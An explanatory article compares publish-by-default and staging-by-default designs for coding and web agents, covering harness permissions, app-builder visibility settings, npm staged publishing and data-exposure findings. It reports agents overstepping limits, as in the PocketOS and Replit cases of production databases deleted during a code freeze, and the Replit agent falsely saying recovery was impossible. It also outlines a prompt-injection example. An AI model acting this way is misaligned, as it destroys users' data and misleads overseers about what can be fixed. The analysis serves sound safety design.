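# Publish-by-default and staging-by-default in autonomous coding and web agents

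## Which actions are at issue and what a default decides

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, runs it through a tool, reads the result and then chooses again. Coding agents work on software, usually through a terminal or an editor, and web agents operate a browser. Both can now end a task with something that other people notice, such as a new version of a website or an email to a customer. The makers of an agent therefore have to choose a default, which is what the agent does at that point if the user has changed no setting and given no instruction. Under publish-by-default, the agent carries out the action as part of the task. Under staging-by-default, it keeps the result where it has no outside effect until a separate release step puts it into effect. Some products instead have the agent ask the user just before a particular action (confirmation), or have a second model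 approve or block the action (automated review).

Agents already do a large volume of such work. After a session with the makers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software developer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that an agent lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). People still review the critical changes by hand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests each week after human review.

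### How an agent's work leaves the workspace

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent loop. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the proposal and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. In OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent documented in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), the turn normally ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. The basic loop handles private and public actions the same way. A test run and an email to four thousand people both reach the harness as tool requests, so a designer has to add any difference in treatment.

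Most of a coding task stays inside the workspace, meaning the agent's own copy of the files and the machine it runs on. A few software terms describe what happens to work that leaves it. A repository stores a project's files and their history. A branch is a parallel line of work in a repository, and edits on it don't affect other branches until someone merges them. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page where colleagues can comment and approve. Production is the running system that real users depend on. A staging environment is a copy of that system where a team tries changes before release. A preview is a temporary copy of a site, built from one branch, with its own web address.

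Five kinds of outward action matter most here. A push copies changes from the workspace to a shared repository, where colleagues can see them and automatic jobs may start. A deployment replaces what runs in production. Publishing puts a package in a public registry or a page at a public address, where strangers can copy it within seconds. Sending a message passes it to a mail or chat service, which delivers it to other people. A purchase submits an order and a payment to a seller, who may act on the order at once.

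These actions overlap in practice. Many teams configure their repository so that any change to the main branch goes live automatically, which makes pushing to that branch a deployment. The actions also differ in how reversible they are. Hsu and colleagues grade opening a pull request as reversible, merging code as semi-reversible and writing to a customer as hard to reverse.

### Four places where a default can sit

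OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as overridable starting points, the model's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. The default for an outward action can come from the model's training, its prompt, the product's permission settings or the service that receives the action. Different people control these sources, which may set conflicting defaults.

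OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes the behavior OpenAI trains its models toward, says that asking users to confirm every step would often be impractical, and that constant questions about trivial steps could teach them to approve everything. It relies instead on an agreed scope, which sets the sub-goals the model may pursue, the time, money or access it may use, and when it must pause. Within that scope, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can undo itself. Users cannot waive the model's duty to stay within a scope, but they and the product's designers decide what the scope includes.

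In one of the document's worked examples, a user tells the model to book a whole business trip to London through a saved account. The model first lists what it is about to reserve, with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks whether to start, so one answer covers several purchases. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document, because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. A default that exists only in training is a tendency that nothing outside the model enforces.

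OpenDev's prompt, the text that the product places ahead of the user's request, lets the agent edit files and run tests freely but lists operations that need the user's confirmation. Some are destructive, such as dropping a database table, and some are hard to reverse, such as overwriting a repository's shared history. A third group, headed "Actions visible to others", covers pushing code, opening, closing or commenting on pull requests and issues, sending messages, posting to external services, and changing shared infrastructure or permissions. Bui explains in the prompt that a pause does little harm, while an unintended message or a deleted branch can do a great deal. Users can lift the rule by asking for more autonomy, but approval of an action in one context does not extend to the same action in another.

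Claude Code appears to use a different test for when to ask. *Proceed Without Asking*, a user's complaint by Milco from mid-2026, quotes a passage from the agent's prompt: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The agent was to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco got the passage from the agent itself, so it is weaker evidence than a published file. If the wording is right, the two prompts differ on whether to ask before pushing a side branch. OpenDev's agent should ask because other people can see the push, while Claude Code's agent should go ahead if the push follows from the request, because the user can delete the branch afterwards.

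A web agent needs a slightly different rule, because almost everything it does happens on someone else's site. In February 2025, Willison posted part of the prompt for OpenAI's browser agent Operator, from a copy Johann Rehberger had obtained. The prompt required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart.

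The harness enforces permission settings, so they work even when the model doesn't follow its prompt. OpenDev has three levels. Manual requires approval for every tool call, Semi-Auto requires it for everything except read-only commands, and Auto approves everything except a short list of catastrophic commands that the software always blocks. Users can also store rules that persist across sessions, and a rule can match on the first word of a command. A user who is tired of approving `git commit` might allow every command that starts with `git`, which also approves `git push`, perhaps without the user noticing.

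An agent's settings and its prompt can conflict. At the Auto level, OpenDev's harness would allow a push, and the instruction in the prompt is the only barrier. At the Manual level, the harness interrupts even the file edits that the prompt allows.

The service that receives an action is the last place where it can be stopped or delayed. A code host can refuse direct changes to the main branch and accept only reviewed pull requests. A mail service can hold a message for a few seconds, and a shop can allow cancellation until the parcel ships. These rules apply to people and agents alike. The agent's operator can get part of the same protection by issuing credentials that do not reach production or that cap spending. Hsu and colleagues list such credentials among controls on tools. They put changes to branch protection, the setting that restricts changes to a main branch, in the same class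 as production deployments. That seems right, since an agent with the credentials to turn off the protection is hardly subject to it.

### Three sources of harm

Which harms a default can prevent depends on where they start. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the browser agent in January, divides the risks by which party is "misaligned": the model, the website or the user. The term covers even simple mistakes, such as a mistyped date. The division is useful, and OpenAI kept harmful requests and model mistakes as separate categories in the card for Operator's successor.

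Mistakes are the most ordinary source. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Models have improved greatly since then, so the error rate is out of date, but a misdirected email is still as hard to take back.

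This category also includes overeagerness, in which an agent pursues the user's own goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, and acting in the wrong place. Ji and colleagues recount the PocketOS case of 2026, in which an agent reportedly had a task in the staging environment and deleted the company's production database along with its backups. Car-rental businesses that relied on the system could not work normally.

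An attacker can also take over the agent through prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or message leads the agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks about a tax credit and mentions a social security number. The model finds a page that recommends checking eligibility at a web address with the number added to it. Opening that address would send the number to whoever runs the site. Opening the address involves no purchase or message, so a list of outward actions limited to the five above would not include it.

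Finally, the user may intend the harm, for example by asking an agent to set up a fraudulent shop or order a restricted chemical. An agent that obeys has made no error from the user's point of view. Asking for confirmation is less useful here than it is for a misdirected email or a strange payment, which a user who wants the right result has a reason to reject. A fraudster asked to confirm the launch of a fake shop will say yes.

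### One task under four defaults

Suppose the manager of a small software company tells an agent to "update the pricing page and tell customers". The monthly price is going from $25 to $29, but the agent types $19 by mistake. The early steps are the same under every default. The agent finds the page in the repository, edits it, runs the tests and writes an email. The tests pass because none of them checks the price. "Tell customers" could authorise the agent to send the email or merely ask for a draft. Unless the manager says more, the default determines whether the agent sends the email.

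If the product publishes by default, the agent merges its change, the site updates and the email goes to 4,000 people before the manager reads a summary. If the manager notices the error, they can restore the earlier page in a minute or two, which is a rollback, but they cannot unsend the emails. The company can only compensate for those, by sending a correction or honouring the lower price for a while.

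With staging, the agent pushes a side branch and opens a pull request, the host builds a preview, and the email waits as a draft in the mailing tool. Customers see nothing until the manager merges the change and presses send. The manager can view the page as a customer would, and has a fair chance of spotting the $19 if they do. Colleagues can already see the pull request, and under OpenDev's prompt the agent would ask before opening it. The manager also has to choose the order of release. If the email goes first, customers will click through to the old price.

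Under confirmation, the agent works until it is about to deploy, asks the manager for approval, and asks again before sending the email. If the manager isn't there to answer, the task stalls. The manager can judge only what the question shows them. If it reads "Send this message to 4,000 customers?" and doesn't show the message, the manager may check the recipients but will approve the email without seeing that the price is wrong.

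In automated review, a second model checks the same two actions, and the manager hears nothing unless the model blocks one. Because both actions fit the request, the model can catch the wrong price only if the right one appears in what it reads, perhaps in the manager's earlier messages. It is more likely to catch an action that does not fit the request, such as an email to a list of job applicants.

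### When waiting is worth its cost

A small calculation shows why the page and the email may deserve different defaults. It is an illustration, with invented figures. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *r* the share of that harm that someone can recover afterwards. Acting at once then carries an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Let *d* be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of review and delay, which the company pays on every action whether it is right or wrong. Staging cuts the expected loss to *p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *H* and adds *c*. It is therefore the cheaper choice when

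*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *c*

If *p* = 1%, *H* = $10,000, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = $10, the left side is $5 for a deployment that the company can mostly roll back (*r* = 0.9). That is less than the $10 it costs to wait, so the page should go out immediately. For the email, with *r* = 0, the left side is $50, so the email should wait. At these rates, the company pays for 200 reviews, or $2,000, for each error that a reviewer catches, which is worthwhile if the error would do $10,000 of lasting harm but not if it would do $1,000.

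The result is sensitive to these estimates. If the reviewer catches one error in ten instead of half, the email's figure falls to $10 and waiting only breaks even. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the deployment's figure rises to $25 and the page should wait as well. At the rate of 13 errors in 100 that OpenAI found in the unprotected Operator, an irreversible mistake would need to cost only about $154 to justify a ten-dollar review. The value of *r* is also open to dispute. Hsu and colleagues class production deployment as irreversible, which would make *r* 0 instead of 0.9. A line of text on a web page is among the easiest changes to roll back, but a deployment that rewrites a customer database may be close to irreversible.

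The inequality also treats delay and harm as if they fell on the same party, but the manager bears the delay and the customers may bear much of the harm. It also handles accidents better than deliberate harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent picks the moment and aims for a large *H*, so an error rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to *p*. When the user is both the wrongdoer and the reviewer, *d* is zero, so the left side cannot exceed *c* however much other people are harmed.

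## The case for publishing directly and correcting afterwards

People who favour publishing directly think that most mistakes do little lasting harm and that waiting does more harm than it seems to. This is plausible for much of what agents make. If a wedding page gives the wrong start time, the couple can correct it that evening and few guests will notice the mistake.

The delay caused by staging is easiest to see when one person runs many projects. A customer of Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, runs about 135 of them through Anthropic's model Claude. Claude can edit the apps, but each change stays in preview until the customer clicks Publish. In *Expose publish_base44_app + get_app_publish_status via the MCP*, a request on Base44's feedback board, the customer calls that click the largest bottleneck to running everything autonomously and asks for a command that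 would let Claude publish its own changes. The click takes a second, but every change to every app has to wait until the customer is at a screen. Someone with 135 apps is also unlikely to inspect each change closely, so the wait may add very little checking.

Many people who build this way have never used a branch or a pull request. a16z's *Anyone Can Code Now* (2026), an interview with the chief executive of the web host Netlify, puts the potential market at 3 billion spreadsheet users, compared with 17 million JavaScript developers. It describes people who build an app in ChatGPT almost by accident and then discover that it needs a host. They want a working site and see a staged change as an unfinished job.

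Netlify grew by hosting sites that people made with AI tools. danjcleary's *How Netlify Is Winning The Age of AI Agents* reports that ChatGPT users were soon creating a thousand Netlify sites a day. The app builder Bolt.new, launched in November 2024, let users click a button, get a link to a live site and claim the project on Netlify later if they wanted to own or manage it.

Publishing early can also reveal faults that go unnoticed in a private copy. A preview has few visitors, and most of them already know what the page is meant to do. Some features also cannot work in a preview. A private Netlify project cannot receive webhooks, the automatic notices that a payment service such as Stripe sends when a customer pays, so a shop's owner cannot check that it handles them until the shop is public. Software teams that frequently release small changes make a similar argument, and a later section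 examines their record.

The case also depends on easy reversal. Netlify lets owners switch a project between public and private at any time. On Lovable, another app builder, anyone who can publish a project can also take it offline, and a company's approval rules never prevent that. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and taking a site down does not delete copies visitors have already made.

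### How a prompt becomes a public site

A Lovable user describes an app in a chat, and the agent writes the code and shows a preview. When the user clicks Publish, a dialog suggests an address ending in lovable.app, checks the database rules and software packages for security problems, and shows who will be able to visit. A second click copies the project to that address. The user can also ask the agent to publish, and the agent asks for approval unless the user has set publishing to auto-approve.

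Later edits generally stay off the live site until the user publishes again. But when the user accepts a draft, its changes to the database structure take effect in the live app immediately, while the matching pages don't go live until the next release.

Publishing a site without being asked is different from making it public once the user publishes it. An agent that puts a site online before the user asks for a release has decided to publish. If the user clicks Publish and the site turns out to be open to the whole internet, the user decided to publish, and the product's default determined the audience.

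App builders are more cautious about publishing than their reputation suggests. Replit keeps previews private and makes publishing a separate step. Base44's *Managing access* and Vercel's *Deployments*, the guide to publishing from Vercel's app builder v0, describe similar arrangements. Under their normal settings, these products publish only when asked. Until July 2026, however, deploying a new project on Netlify put it straight on a public address.

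| Product | What puts a site online | Who can visit by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | The user clicks Publish, or asks in chat and approves | Anyone with the address |
| Replit | The user clicks Publish | Anyone, for apps in a personal workspace; a restricted group, for apps in an organisation's workspace |
| Base44 | The user clicks Publish | Base44 suggests a setting; landing pages and portfolios are open to anyone without a login |
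| Netlify | A person or an agent deploys | Only the team and its guests, for most teams created since 28 July 2026; anyone, for older teams that kept the old default |
| Vercel's v0 | The user publishes | Probably anyone with the address |

The entry for v0 is an inference. In 2025, Vercel required a login by default for every deployment except the latest production one, and a published v0 site is a production deployment.

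Netlify has changed its defaults the most since May. *Keep projects private by default with project visibility* (2026) announced on 28 July that new teams on Netlify's Free, Personal and Pro plans would start with private projects. This includes projects that agents create, and the owner has to take a separate step to make a project public. Netlify says public addresses made sense when deploying was the hard part and people meant nearly everything to be seen. Many deployments are now prototypes, internal tools or unfinished work by agents. The change is a substantial concession from a company that had done well out of direct publishing. However, existing teams keep the public default unless they change it, and Enterprise, open-source and legacy plans do not have the setting. Taskade (2026), a smaller app builder, had already made new apps "Secret" by default in January.

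Lovable still makes published sites public by default but now gives users more ways to restrict access. In March, according to Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?*, only Business and Enterprise customers could limit a site to their workspace. Other users had to add a login page or set up their own network controls. Free and Pro users can now restrict a site to people they invite.

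Lovable also asks users to review critical security findings before they publish an app that uses its built-in database, though they can still choose "Publish anyway". An administrator can block such releases, and Lovable has extended that block to requests that arrive through chat, Slack or other programs. Base44's security scan warns the user without stopping the release, according to its *Quick start guide*.

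A separate Lovable setting controls who can open a project and its code in the editor. Lovable removed the public option from that setting in April 2026, but this did not make any published site private.

### Agents that release their own work

Some services now let an agent do more of the release. On 18 May, Lovable (2026) opened a preview of a server that lets outside agents, such as Claude Code, create a project, run database commands and deploy the app. The user never has to open Lovable, so whether they are asked to confirm anything may depend on how they have configured the outside agent. In March, Netlify (2026) added a command to its command-line tool for building a site from a prompt, along with "anonymous deploys", which appear to let an agent put a site online before anyone has logged in. Lovable users still buy domains themselves, through the workspace settings. Lovable's own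 agent can connect a domain to a site but asks the user to confirm.

A coding agent's full-access mode applies the same approach on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two controls. The sandbox is an environment that limits which files Codex can change and whether its commands can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user for approval. By default, Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the sandbox, and asks when it needs to go beyond it.

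Full access in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. If the computer holds credentials for a web host, Codex can then deploy a site by running another command during the task. OpenAI named the sandbox setting `danger-full-access`, and users must select it themselves.

The argument that approval requests interrupt the user is weaker here than it is for the person with 135 apps. The sandbox already lets Codex do most routine work without asking, which OpenAI says reduces approval fatigue. Full access mainly adds actions beyond the workspace, where mistakes are likely to do more harm. A user who keeps getting the same unnecessary approval request can write a rule that allows that kind of command outside the sandbox, instead of granting full access.

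### The exposed apps of May 2026

The main evidence against publishing directly comes from Red Access, an Israeli security firm. While studying how employees use AI tools without their companies' approval, the firm found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify.

The best figure for how many of these assets exposed sensitive data is about 2,000, or 0.5%, though press accounts disagree. Red Access's own article in The Hacker News (2026) reports that roughly 5,000 of the assets "looked corporate" and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same breakdown. PPC Land (2026), summarising WIRED's report of 7 May, reports that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no access controls and that close to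 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* gives a figure of about 5,000 for sensitive exposures, but seems to have applied that description to the larger group.

Some of these exposures were serious. Axios verified several, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Red Access also reported a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Dor Zvi, the firm's chief executive, said a few apps would have let a stranger take over as administrator.

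By default, the four platforms host customers' apps on platform-owned domains, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. This missed unindexed pages and apps on customers' own domains, so the true number of exposed apps could be higher. The search also found only public apps, and without a count of the private ones, nobody can work out how often users choose the wrong setting.

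The search also could not show what the owners intended. Most of the 380,000 assets may be landing pages and portfolios that people wanted everyone to see. Some of the apparent leaks may have contained invented data, as the security researcher Joel Margolis pointed out, and WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw was real. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps and that they confirmed the exposure, which is much firmer evidence but covers far fewer apps. The firm also sells a product for finding such apps, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

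Even with these doubts, 0.5% may be enough to justify a brief check. If asking users who should see their site takes ten cents' worth of their time and prevents half of these exposures, the question would be worth asking if the average exposure did at least about $38 of lasting harm. A leaked holiday plan might do less harm than that, but a hospital's leaked patient notes would easily do more. The 0.5% could be too low, because it leaves out purely personal apps, or too high, because it may include test data.

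The episode also offers some evidence about correcting afterwards. Red Access shared its findings with Axios on a Monday, and by Wednesday some of the apps were no longer accessible, so owners or platforms could evidently act fast once they knew. But an outside firm had to tell them, and anyone could have opened the same pages in the meantime.

### Whether visibility is the user's choice

The platforms that responded denied leaking anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting "with a single click", and that people should expect public apps to be accessible. Blake Brodie, speaking for Base44 and its parent company, Wix, said the exposures resulted from how users configured their apps and that switching off the access controls was a deliberate action. Lovable said configuration was ultimately the creator's responsibility.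 Netlify did not respond.

Three of the companies also objected to how Red Access handled the matter. Lovable and Base44 said the firm had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) quotes Masad's complaint that Replit had less than 24 hours' notice, and mentions two security products Replit had recently released.

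These replies are partly right. A public web page is not a security breach, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. But users can only choose a setting their plan includes. On 8 May, the day after WIRED's report, Replit (2026) announced private and password-protected publishing for its Starter and Core plans. It had previously limited both options to Pro and Enterprise customers. Until about the time of Masad's reply, many Replit users who wanted a restricted app had to pay more or build a login themselves. The "single click" is also doubtful, because by August Replit was telling users to unpublish a live app, choose a new setting and publish again.

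Brodie's claim has a similar weakness. The April version of Base44's *Managing access*, which predates the Red Access report, says the product automatically made landing pages and portfolios public without a login. An internal dashboard should not fall into that category, so many of the exposed apps may still have been public because of something their owners did. Base44 also reserved private apps for paying customers, and still does. Yet it advises builders to start with the most restrictive setting that works, because "you can't un-expose data that's already been leaked."

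Defaults matter most to people who do not know they have a decision to make. Zvi gives the example of his mother, who builds apps with Lovable and, he thinks, would never consider which kinds of user should have access to what. He also compares the exposures to earlier leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service, where companies including Verizon left data open to the public. Many security specialists blamed Amazon's confusing settings as well as the customers.

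A mistaken private setting is also easier to discover than a mistaken public one. The first customer who can't get into an accidentally private shop will probably complain, and both Netlify and Base44 show such visitors how to request access. But staff can use an accidentally public directory as normal, so nobody has a reason to check the setting. For an app that holds other people's data, this seems a stronger reason for a private default than the number of exposed apps.

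A private default has drawbacks. On Netlify's Free and Personal plans, only the owner can see a private project, so a freelancer who wants to show a draft to a client has to make it public or pay for a higher plan. Lovable already lets free users invite people by email, and combining a private default with free invitations would remove much of this problem.

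## The case for staging work and leaving release to a person

A private default limits who can see a site that is already online, while staging holds back the site, email, or software package until a person releases it. The argument for staging has four premises: preparing work and releasing it are separate acts, nearly all of an agent's value lies in the preparation, mistakes do the least harm before release, and a person can review one finished result more easily than a long series of single commands. If all four hold, a product can let its agent prepare work freely and leave the release to a person, and the user loses very little.

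Programmers separated preparing changes from releasing them long before agents existed. A programmer can finish a change on a branch and leave it there for a week without affecting anyone. Outside code, the two steps are harder to separate. A web agent can fill in a restaurant's booking form and stop before submitting it, but someone else may take the table while the form waits.

The premise about value fits the way people use coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the May 2025 launch post for the cloud version of Codex, reports that a task usually takes 1 to 30 minutes. Opening a pull request at the end takes the user one click.

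That click can delay other work, though. In *Codex Cloud not able to create automatic PRs*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that slow tests and a preview deployment start only once a pull request exists. Codex can produce four versions of the same change, and the user has to wait about two minutes after each click before opening the next pull request, so opening all four takes at least six minutes. The user objects to the agent stopping before it opens a pull request, but still wants to review the tests and the preview before approving anything. An agent that opened the pull request itself and left the merge to a person would meet both needs.

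In the pricing example, a manager who spots the $19 in a pull request has only one correction to make, while after release the company has 4,000 wrong emails to deal with. Staging helps less if the mistake is easy to reverse or the reviewer is likely to miss it.

A pull request should be easier to judge than a series of commands, because it leaves out the dead ends and shows only the net change. A user who approves commands one at a time doesn't know what the agent will do next, and many of the commands lead nowhere. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands may have been fine. A later section covers how well reviewers judge pull requests in practice. However, a pull request shows only changes to files, so the proposed code may look perfect even if the agent deleted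 a database along the way.

### The forms that staging takes

A coding agent usually stages its work on its own branch and opens a pull request, and merging is the release step. If nobody wants the work, someone can close the pull request and leave the main branch unchanged.

A preview lets a reviewer use a new feature instead of reading its code, which helps people who cannot read code. However, a preview can still affect the live product if the two share services. For example, if the preview connects to the live database, a test order placed there is recorded as a real order.

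Separate databases deal with that problem. The agent works on a development database with sample or copied data, while the published app uses a production database that the agent cannot change. If the agent deletes every row by mistake, the published app keeps its data.

For messages, the equivalent is a saved draft, which shows the reviewer exactly what will go out. A confirmation question may not.

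Infrastructure (the servers, databases and settings that software runs on) is harder to copy, so some tools show a plan instead. Railway, which hosts apps and databases, collects changes to a project into a batch, such as adding a service, changing a setting or removing a database. Customers see a list of the differences and can discard any of them, and nothing takes effect until they press deploy, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog.

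Showing the user a plan is a weaker safeguard if the agent can approve the plan itself. Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan before it writes any code, but according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules eventually approves the plan on a timer if the user leaves the page. This does little harm because the code stays on Google's machine until the user publishes it. If an agent used the same timer for a plan to delete a database, the deletion could go ahead without the user's approval, which would amount to publishing by default after a delay.

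### What cloud coding agents can push

Cloud coding agents run on the provider's machines while the user does something else. Staging suits them well because the user may not be there to answer a confirmation prompt. Four of the main agents, from GitHub, OpenAI, Google and Cognition, present their code for review, but they differ in how much they can do without a person.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has the tightest limits of the agents that push their own work. It can access only the repository it is working in. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and any protection on other branches still applies.

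Copilot's default also covers what happens after a push. Many repositories run workflows, automatic jobs that test or deploy code when something changes. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so bad code on a side branch could do damage before anyone merges it. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and no workflow runs until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows".

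GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) concedes that requiring approval for these workflows slows feedback on Copilot's work. Since March, repository administrators have been able to turn the requirement off, but GitHub kept it on by default. GitHub warns that turning it off may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

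If a repository requires approvals before a merge, GitHub also bars the person who asked Copilot for the work from supplying one of them, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. Without this rule, a developer could write code through the agent and then approve it as if it were a colleague's.

Copilot seems to have changed when it opens a pull request. In October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), it opened a draft as soon as it started work. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes an agent that prepares a branch and lets the user decide whether to open a pull request. In GitHub's review instructions, Copilot still requests a review when it finishes, so the behaviour may depend on how the user starts the task.

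Codex and Jules stop earlier. At its launch, Codex committed its changes in its own environment and left the user to open a pull request. The 2026 forum thread describes the same arrangement. Jules sends nothing to GitHub until the user clicks "Publish branch" or "Publish PR", according to Google's *Reviewing code changes*.

Devin, Cognition's agent, has much wider access. Its documentation from November 2026 lists write access to code, pull requests and workflows, and permission to create repositories. Cognition recommends that customers protect their main branch so that checks pass "before Devin can merge changes", which implies that Devin can merge where no protection exists. An older page, *SDLC integration*, describes a process in which human engineers review Devin's pull requests and decide whether to merge them. The two descriptions are compatible, but human review is only customary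 unless the customer sets up a rule requiring it. Devin's permissions also belong to the whole organisation rather than to the person running it, so an employee who cannot change a repository might still be able to have Devin change it.

| Agent | What it can push before a person acts | Who opens the pull request | When workflows run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | A branch beginning `copilot/` | The agent or the user | After a person approves them |
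| Codex cloud | Nothing | The user | Once the pull request exists |
| Jules | Nothing | The user | Probably once the user publishes |
| Devin | Any branch that the repository's rules leave open | The agent | Probably at once |

The entries with "probably" are inferences from how GitHub normally treats contributors with write access. If they are right, Copilot's approval step is unusual. Such a step matters less for Codex and Jules, because the user has had a chance to look at the code before any workflow starts.

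### Staged publishing on npm

Package registries now offer something similar for software releases. The largest is npm, which GitHub runs and JavaScript developers use to share code. GitHub counts more than 30,000 packages published there each day. Most packages depend on others, so one bad release can reach many projects within hours.

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes a campaign known as Shai-Hulud, in which attackers took over maintainers' accounts and added a malicious script to their packages. As soon as someone installed an infected package, the script searched their computer for credentials, including npm tokens, and used them to publish infected versions of other packages under their usual names. A second wave targeted the automated systems that build and publish software, and it could also destroy data. GitHub announced staged publishing in December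 2025 as part of its response.

Staged publishing became generally available on 22 May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* and npm's own instructions describe the procedure:

1. An automated job builds the package and runs `npm stage publish`. This uploads the finished archive to a queue, where the public cannot install it. The job needs no two-factor authentication, so it can run when nobody is present.
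2. A maintainer finds the new version in the queue, on npm's website or with the command `npm stage list`. They can download the archive and inspect it.
3. The maintainer clicks Approve or runs `npm stage approve`, and confirms their identity with two-factor authentication. Only then can other people install the version. If the maintainer rejects it, npm deletes it from the queue.

Staging helps against a worm because the build job and the maintainer hold different powers. Under trusted publishing, npm gives a recognised build job a short-lived credential instead of a permanent token. That credential can upload a version but cannot approve one, so an attacker who takes over the build system can only add versions to the queue. An agent can work under the same limits, doing everything in a release except the final approval.

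Approval shows that a maintainer was present, but they may not have read the code. GitHub lists differences between a project's source code and its published package as a blind spot in review. Still, a maintainer who reads nothing may notice a release they did not start. That would have helped against Shai-Hulud, which published versions that looked like ordinary updates. npm is gradually rolling out a feature that may weaken this protection. It lets maintainers approve up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check, and an unexpected name is easier to miss in a long list.

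Staged publishing is optional, and the ordinary `npm publish` command still releases a version immediately. npm warns that adding staging "does not make your account or org more secure" by itself. Maintainers also have to delete tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, forbid publishing by token for each package, and limit their build jobs to staging.

GitHub is closing part of this gap with npm tokens, introduced in September, that can stage a version but cannot publish it (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). These tokens can still change the labels that determine which version people get by default, so someone who steals one might be able to direct users to an old version with a known flaw. Starting in January 2027, GitHub aims to prevent direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Build jobs that use trusted publishing will apparently still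 be able to publish directly if the maintainer allows it.

GitHub does not appear to have published any figures on how many maintainers use staging. Among the early reactions collected in InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available*, the security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on that day, while a Hacker News commenter pointed out that it helps only if maintainers use it. The package tools pnpm and Yarn have also added support, but that doesn't show how many maintainers use it. Uptake matters more here than for most safeguards, because a package without staging can still carry a worm to everyone who installs it. A Reddit commenter called the feature "a reduction in spread rate", which seems about right.

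### Replit: one database for testing and live data

The best-known accident with a coding agent happened on Replit, which had no staging for data at the time. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

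Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody is supposed to change the software, and had repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report on the case, a file of standing instructions also told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, which changes the database. It later wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but nobody disputes that the agent ran the command during the freeze.

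At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, though SaaStr had assumed otherwise. Users could preview new code before publishing it, which gave the impression of staging, but the agent's commands changed the live data immediately.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but this was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr calls the statement a lie but reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance may explain it just as well. Either way, Lemkin nearly lost the data because of it. Fortune quotes Lemkin as saying that, with more knowledge of AI, "I would have challenged that". The lasting harm was smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin described the records as real but the product as a demo, and the main loss as about 100 hours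 of work.

Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also improved its restore function and started work on a mode where users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

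The separation is now standard. Replit's agent can read an up-to-date copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. When the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by adding a column, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes and approves it. The user can first test the new version on a temporary copy of the production database.

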